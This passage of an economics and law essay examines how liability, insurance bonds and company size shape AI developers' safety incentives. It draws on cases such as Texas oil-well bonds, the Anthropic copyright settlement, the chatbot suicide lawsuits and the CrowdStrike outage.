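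The need to check compliance makes the legal problem worse. A developer that secretly broke the agreement could gain a lead, so each would want to know what the others were building and how much computing power they were using. Antitrust authorities are usually suspicious when competitors share such information. Outside evaluators could reduce the problem by reporting only whether each developer had kept to the limit.

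So far the companies have agreed to much less. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. But the signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, and Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that this may raise antitrust concerns.

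Gan doesn't expect the accord to slow the race, because each developer would still gain as much as before by going faster. Better audits might lead developers to do more safety research, but the benefit would be limited. In his main example, raising safety's share of computing from 5% to 25% at every developer lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, partly because the developers respond by racing faster. If they also had a common limit on speed, the chance would be 4%.

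A law that limited every developer's speed would avoid much of the antitrust problem, since the companies would be obeying the government, not making a deal with each other. It would also bind developers that didn't want to join a voluntary agreement. But American law would not bind foreign rivals, and developers could still argue that slowing down would give those rivals the lead.

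## How incentives change with the size of the catastrophe

A developer that delays a model loses the same sales whether the delay prevents a data leak or a pandemic. What it might owe in damages grows with the size of the disaster, but only until the damages exceed what it can pay. In Shavell's model of firms that can't pay in full, a firm able to pay A bears this share of a harm h:

min(h, A) / h

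The table applies this to the illustrative developer worth $1.3 trillion and to a start-up worth $2 billion, treating each company's whole value as money it could pay. The last three columns show the expected yearly saving from a precaution that lowers the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points.

| Harm | Large developer's share | Start-up's share | Saving to large developer | Saving to start-up | Saving to everyone |
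|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100% | 100% | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $100 billion | 100% | 2% | $100 million | $2 million | $100 million |
| $1 trillion | 100% | 0.2% | $1 billion | $2 million | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | 13% | 0.02% | $1.3 billion | $2 million | $10 billion |
| $8 quadrillion (extinction) | 0.016% | 0.000025% | $1.3 billion | $2 million | $8 trillion |

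The large developer's incentive grows a thousandfold as the loss rises from $1 billion to $1 trillion. It grows only another 30% between a $1 trillion loss and extinction, although the harm from extinction is 8,000 times as great. The start-up's incentive stops growing once the loss reaches $2 billion.

Larger disasters are usually rarer, which strengthens this pattern. Suppose the large developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a disaster ten times as harmful is always a tenth as likely. The expected harm is then $10 million a year at every size. The developer bears all of that for a $1 trillion disaster, but only $1.3 million of it for a $10 trillion one and about $1,600 for extinction. Financial pressure on this developer is therefore strongest for losses that could ruin it but that it could still pay. Many AI experts think extinction is far more likely than this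 example assumes, and a developer that agreed with them would expect to lose more from it.

### What victims could collect and what owners could lose

Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in mid-2026, only about a tenth of what its shares were worth after their first day of trading. Trout notes that the assets of AI start-ups are mostly algorithms, brands and the knowledge of their staff, which creditors would struggle to sell after a default. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the staff could leave. Many OpenAI employees threatened to do so in 2023, when the board tried to remove Sam Altman.

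A developer's lack of cash hurts victims more than it protects shareholders. If a $1 trillion claim bankrupted the large developer and victims recovered only $130 billion, shareholders could still lose their entire investment, so they would have nearly as much reason to fear the accident as the table suggests.

Shareholders escape part of the loss if the company has put assets beyond the victims' reach. *Limited Liability* (Carney, 1998) describes several ways to do this. A company can pledge its assets to a friendly lender, who then has first claim on them, or move them abroad. It can also do its dangerous work in a subsidiary and keep its valuable property elsewhere. An AI developer might have one company own its data centres and another run its riskiest models, although courts sometimes disregard such arrangements.

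Companies also avoid paying for part of the harm when victims can't trace it to them. If victims had a 50% chance of proving that link, both companies' shares and savings in the table would halve.

### Why a failing firm may gamble

A firm close to bankruptcy has little left for a court to take. Suppose a developer has $2 billion and must repay $3 billion to its lenders next year. If it does nothing, its shareholders will get nothing. It could instead release a model that it hasn't tested properly. The release has a 20% chance of earning $6 billion, which would leave the shareholders with $5 billion after the debt is repaid. Otherwise it earns nothing and does $4 billion of harm to strangers.

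The shareholders favor the release because they gain $1 billion on average, even though everyone together loses an average of $2 billion. A company with $20 billion and no debts would have to pay for the harm with its own money, so it would not release the model.

This is more extreme than the start-up that skips a safety programme to save cash, because here the danger comes from a bet that is worthwhile only if it succeeds. Trout gives the example of companies in a struggling industry that stake everything on a risky new product. He also reports that Evans and Gilpatric, in their model of firms near bankruptcy, recognised that giving a firm more assets doesn't always make it more careful when a launch is likely to be either a great success or a complete failure.

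A disaster could put even a very large developer in this position. If the one worth $1.3 trillion paid $1.2 trillion in damages, it would have $100 billion left. The disaster would have shown how dangerous its models were, but a precaution against a second $1 trillion disaster would save it only $100 billion, a tenth as much as before.

### Texas oil wells

The best evidence that firms respond to these incentives comes from oil and gas producers in Texas. Producers that go out of business without sealing their wells leave "orphan" wells that can leak into groundwater. A 2001 state law required every producer to post a bond, which works like insurance for damage the producer can't pay for. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based their prices on a company's ability to cover environmental costs and on its safety record.

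In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) measured the effects of the bond requirement by using the way Texas phased it in. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, and producers couldn't change them. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of producers that already had a bond with that of similar producers that didn't need one yet.

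The rule raised the share of producers leaving the industry in a year by 5 to 7 percentage points, according to Boomhower's online appendix. About 28% of the smallest fifth of producers left in the year it took effect, up from about 17% the year before. The share stayed at about 7% for the largest fifth. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

The environmental results were large:

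- The number of orphan wells per lease fell by 65%.
- Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 25%.
- Blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas uncontrollably, fell by 69%.

Boomhower also compared Texas with Louisiana to allow for changes that affected the whole industry. By that comparison, blowouts fell by 51%, which is probably the more reliable figure, although Louisiana's industry is smaller and the estimate is imprecise. He couldn't match blowouts to individual companies, so the evidence of which producers became safer comes from violations. These fell noticeably among small drillers and hardly changed among large ones, which could already pay for their accidents.

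Part of the improvement came from the worst companies leaving, rather than from the remaining ones behaving better. A similar rule for AI might push out small developers with poor safety records and shift their work to the largest developers, whose incentives the rule would hardly change.

These businesses were also very small. Four-fifths earned less than about $1.05 million a year in 2010 dollars, an amount Anthropic took in about every 17 minutes in the first half of 2026. They are good evidence of how firms behave when they are small compared with the harm they can do, but the harm here was limited to a polluted water supply or a burning well.

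### Fuel tanks and work that moves to smaller firms

Michigan once had a state programme that paid to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks, most of them at petrol stations. When the state ended it, tank owners had to turn to private insurers. Yin, Kunreuther and White studied this change in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011). In the working-paper version, they estimated that leaks fell by more than 20% because insurers' prices gave owners a reason to close or replace tanks that were likely to leak.

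That meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years. At an average clean-up cost of $125,000, this saved roughly $400 million, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?*. This strongly supports charging careless firms more, but the risk was unusually easy to price because each leak was a small loss and insurers had thousands of them to learn from. An insurer of frontier developers would face much larger potential losses and have far fewer past incidents to learn from.

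Companies can also respond to liability by handing dangerous work to small firms. If the work makes people ill many years later, the small firm may have closed by the time anyone sues. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied this kind of work and linked the rapid growth of small firms in hazardous industries to changes in liability law in the early 1970s.

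But heavier liability can attract new firms for ordinary market reasons, even if nobody is trying to escape damages. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, which compares American states' laws on toxic pollution, found less support for growth in the number of small firms, though these firms may have specialised in riskier processes. It also found that strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of releases, once the analysis allowed for the possibility that pollution had influenced the states' choice of law.

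More recently, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue oil and gas wells are especially likely to pass to low-revenue companies. The wells still produce about as much as similar ones, but the new owners are less likely to seal them. The data cover California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026). Some of these sales probably just cut costs, since a small company may run an old well more cheaply.

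An AI developer would find it harder than a well owner to transfer its risks to a small contractor. A well is worth little by the end of its life, but a frontier model is most valuable when it is new, so few developers would hand one over. They might give a contractor the riskiest testing, or an old model that still has users.

### What copyright and chatbot deaths have cost

The largest known payment by an AI developer for harm to others is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, agreed in September 2025, with authors who had sued it for downloading pirated copies of their books. Judge William Alsup had ruled that June that training a model on books was lawful fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. The settlement was under 1% of Anthropic's $183 billion valuation at the time, but about a third of its revenue for that year.

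The settlement covered about 480,000 books, at roughly $3,000 each. American law allows up to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately copies, so a trial could in theory have cost Anthropic about $72 billion, or 40% of its valuation. A jury might have awarded far less. Still, a company should fear this kind of loss most, because it was large enough to threaten Anthropic's future but investors could probably have covered it.

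Liability seems to have influenced Anthropic even before authors sued it in August 2024. According to Alsup's ruling, the company had, for legal reasons, become less keen on using pirated books. In February 2024 it hired a former Google executive to find another source, and it then bought and scanned millions of printed books. But it kept the pirated copies, and agreed to destroy them only in the settlement.

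The harm in the chatbot cases is far more serious, but the sums are probably smaller. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue in May 2025, and treated the app as a product for her claims about its design. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families. They didn't disclose the terms, and no jury had decided what the companies owed.

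The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had misused ChatGPT. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four of them over suicides.

Both companies changed their products while the cases were under way. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, which gave up part of its business.

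It is hard to say how much of this the lawsuits caused, because the Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry into companion chatbots in September, California had passed a law on them in October, and the deaths were terrible publicity. Damages alone can't have mattered much to OpenAI. Even an award as large as the $240 million verdict against Tesla would be less than three days' sales for a company of Anthropic's size. The changes suggest that developers can respond quickly to harm even if they could easily afford the damages, at least when the victims are their own users and the public knows about it.

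### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update caused a larger loss when it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud failures, estimated that the outage cost the Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. The worldwide loss was presumably higher.

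CrowdStrike was worth about $83 billion just before the outage, so it could have paid $5.4 billion, but its contracts made that unlikely. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights, said it had lost at least $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyer replied that the company's contract with Delta limited any liability to less than $10 million, at most 2% of Delta's claim.

Delta sued anyway, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge let most of the case go ahead, including a claim of gross negligence, which might get around the limit. A federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by airline passengers in June 2025 because federal law on airlines overrode their claims. CrowdStrike also won dismissal of a shareholder lawsuit in January 2026.

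The stock market reacted much more strongly than the courts. CrowdStrike's shares fell by about 36% in two weeks, which cut its value by some $30 billion, more than five times Parametrix's estimate of the damage. Part of the drop may reflect a general fall in technology shares by early August. Investors were probably more worried that CrowdStrike would lose customers than that it would have to pay damages. But few customers left, and by early 2025 the shares had risen above their pre-outage price.

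After the 2024 outage, CrowdStrike began to test updates more thoroughly and release them in stages, so that a fault would reach only a few computers at first. It also gave customers more control over when to install updates. A security software company would have had to make changes like these to keep its customers, even without lawsuits. The case is therefore good evidence that companies take more care after a disaster they can pay for, but weak evidence that liability is the reason.

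The CrowdStrike case is even weaker evidence about larger disasters. If the outage had been 100 times as costly, it would have done $540 billion of harm, more than six times what CrowdStrike was worth. CrowdStrike, Anthropic and the chatbot companies were able to learn from their mistakes because they survived them. A developer would have to take precautions against a ruinous accident before causing one, as the bonds made Texas drillers do.

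Some precautions that companies take after smaller losses may also help prevent catastrophes. CrowdStrike's staged updates should make a $540 billion outage less likely, since the same kind of fault could cause both smaller and larger outages. But parental controls on a chatbot won't stop it from helping someone make a biological weapon.
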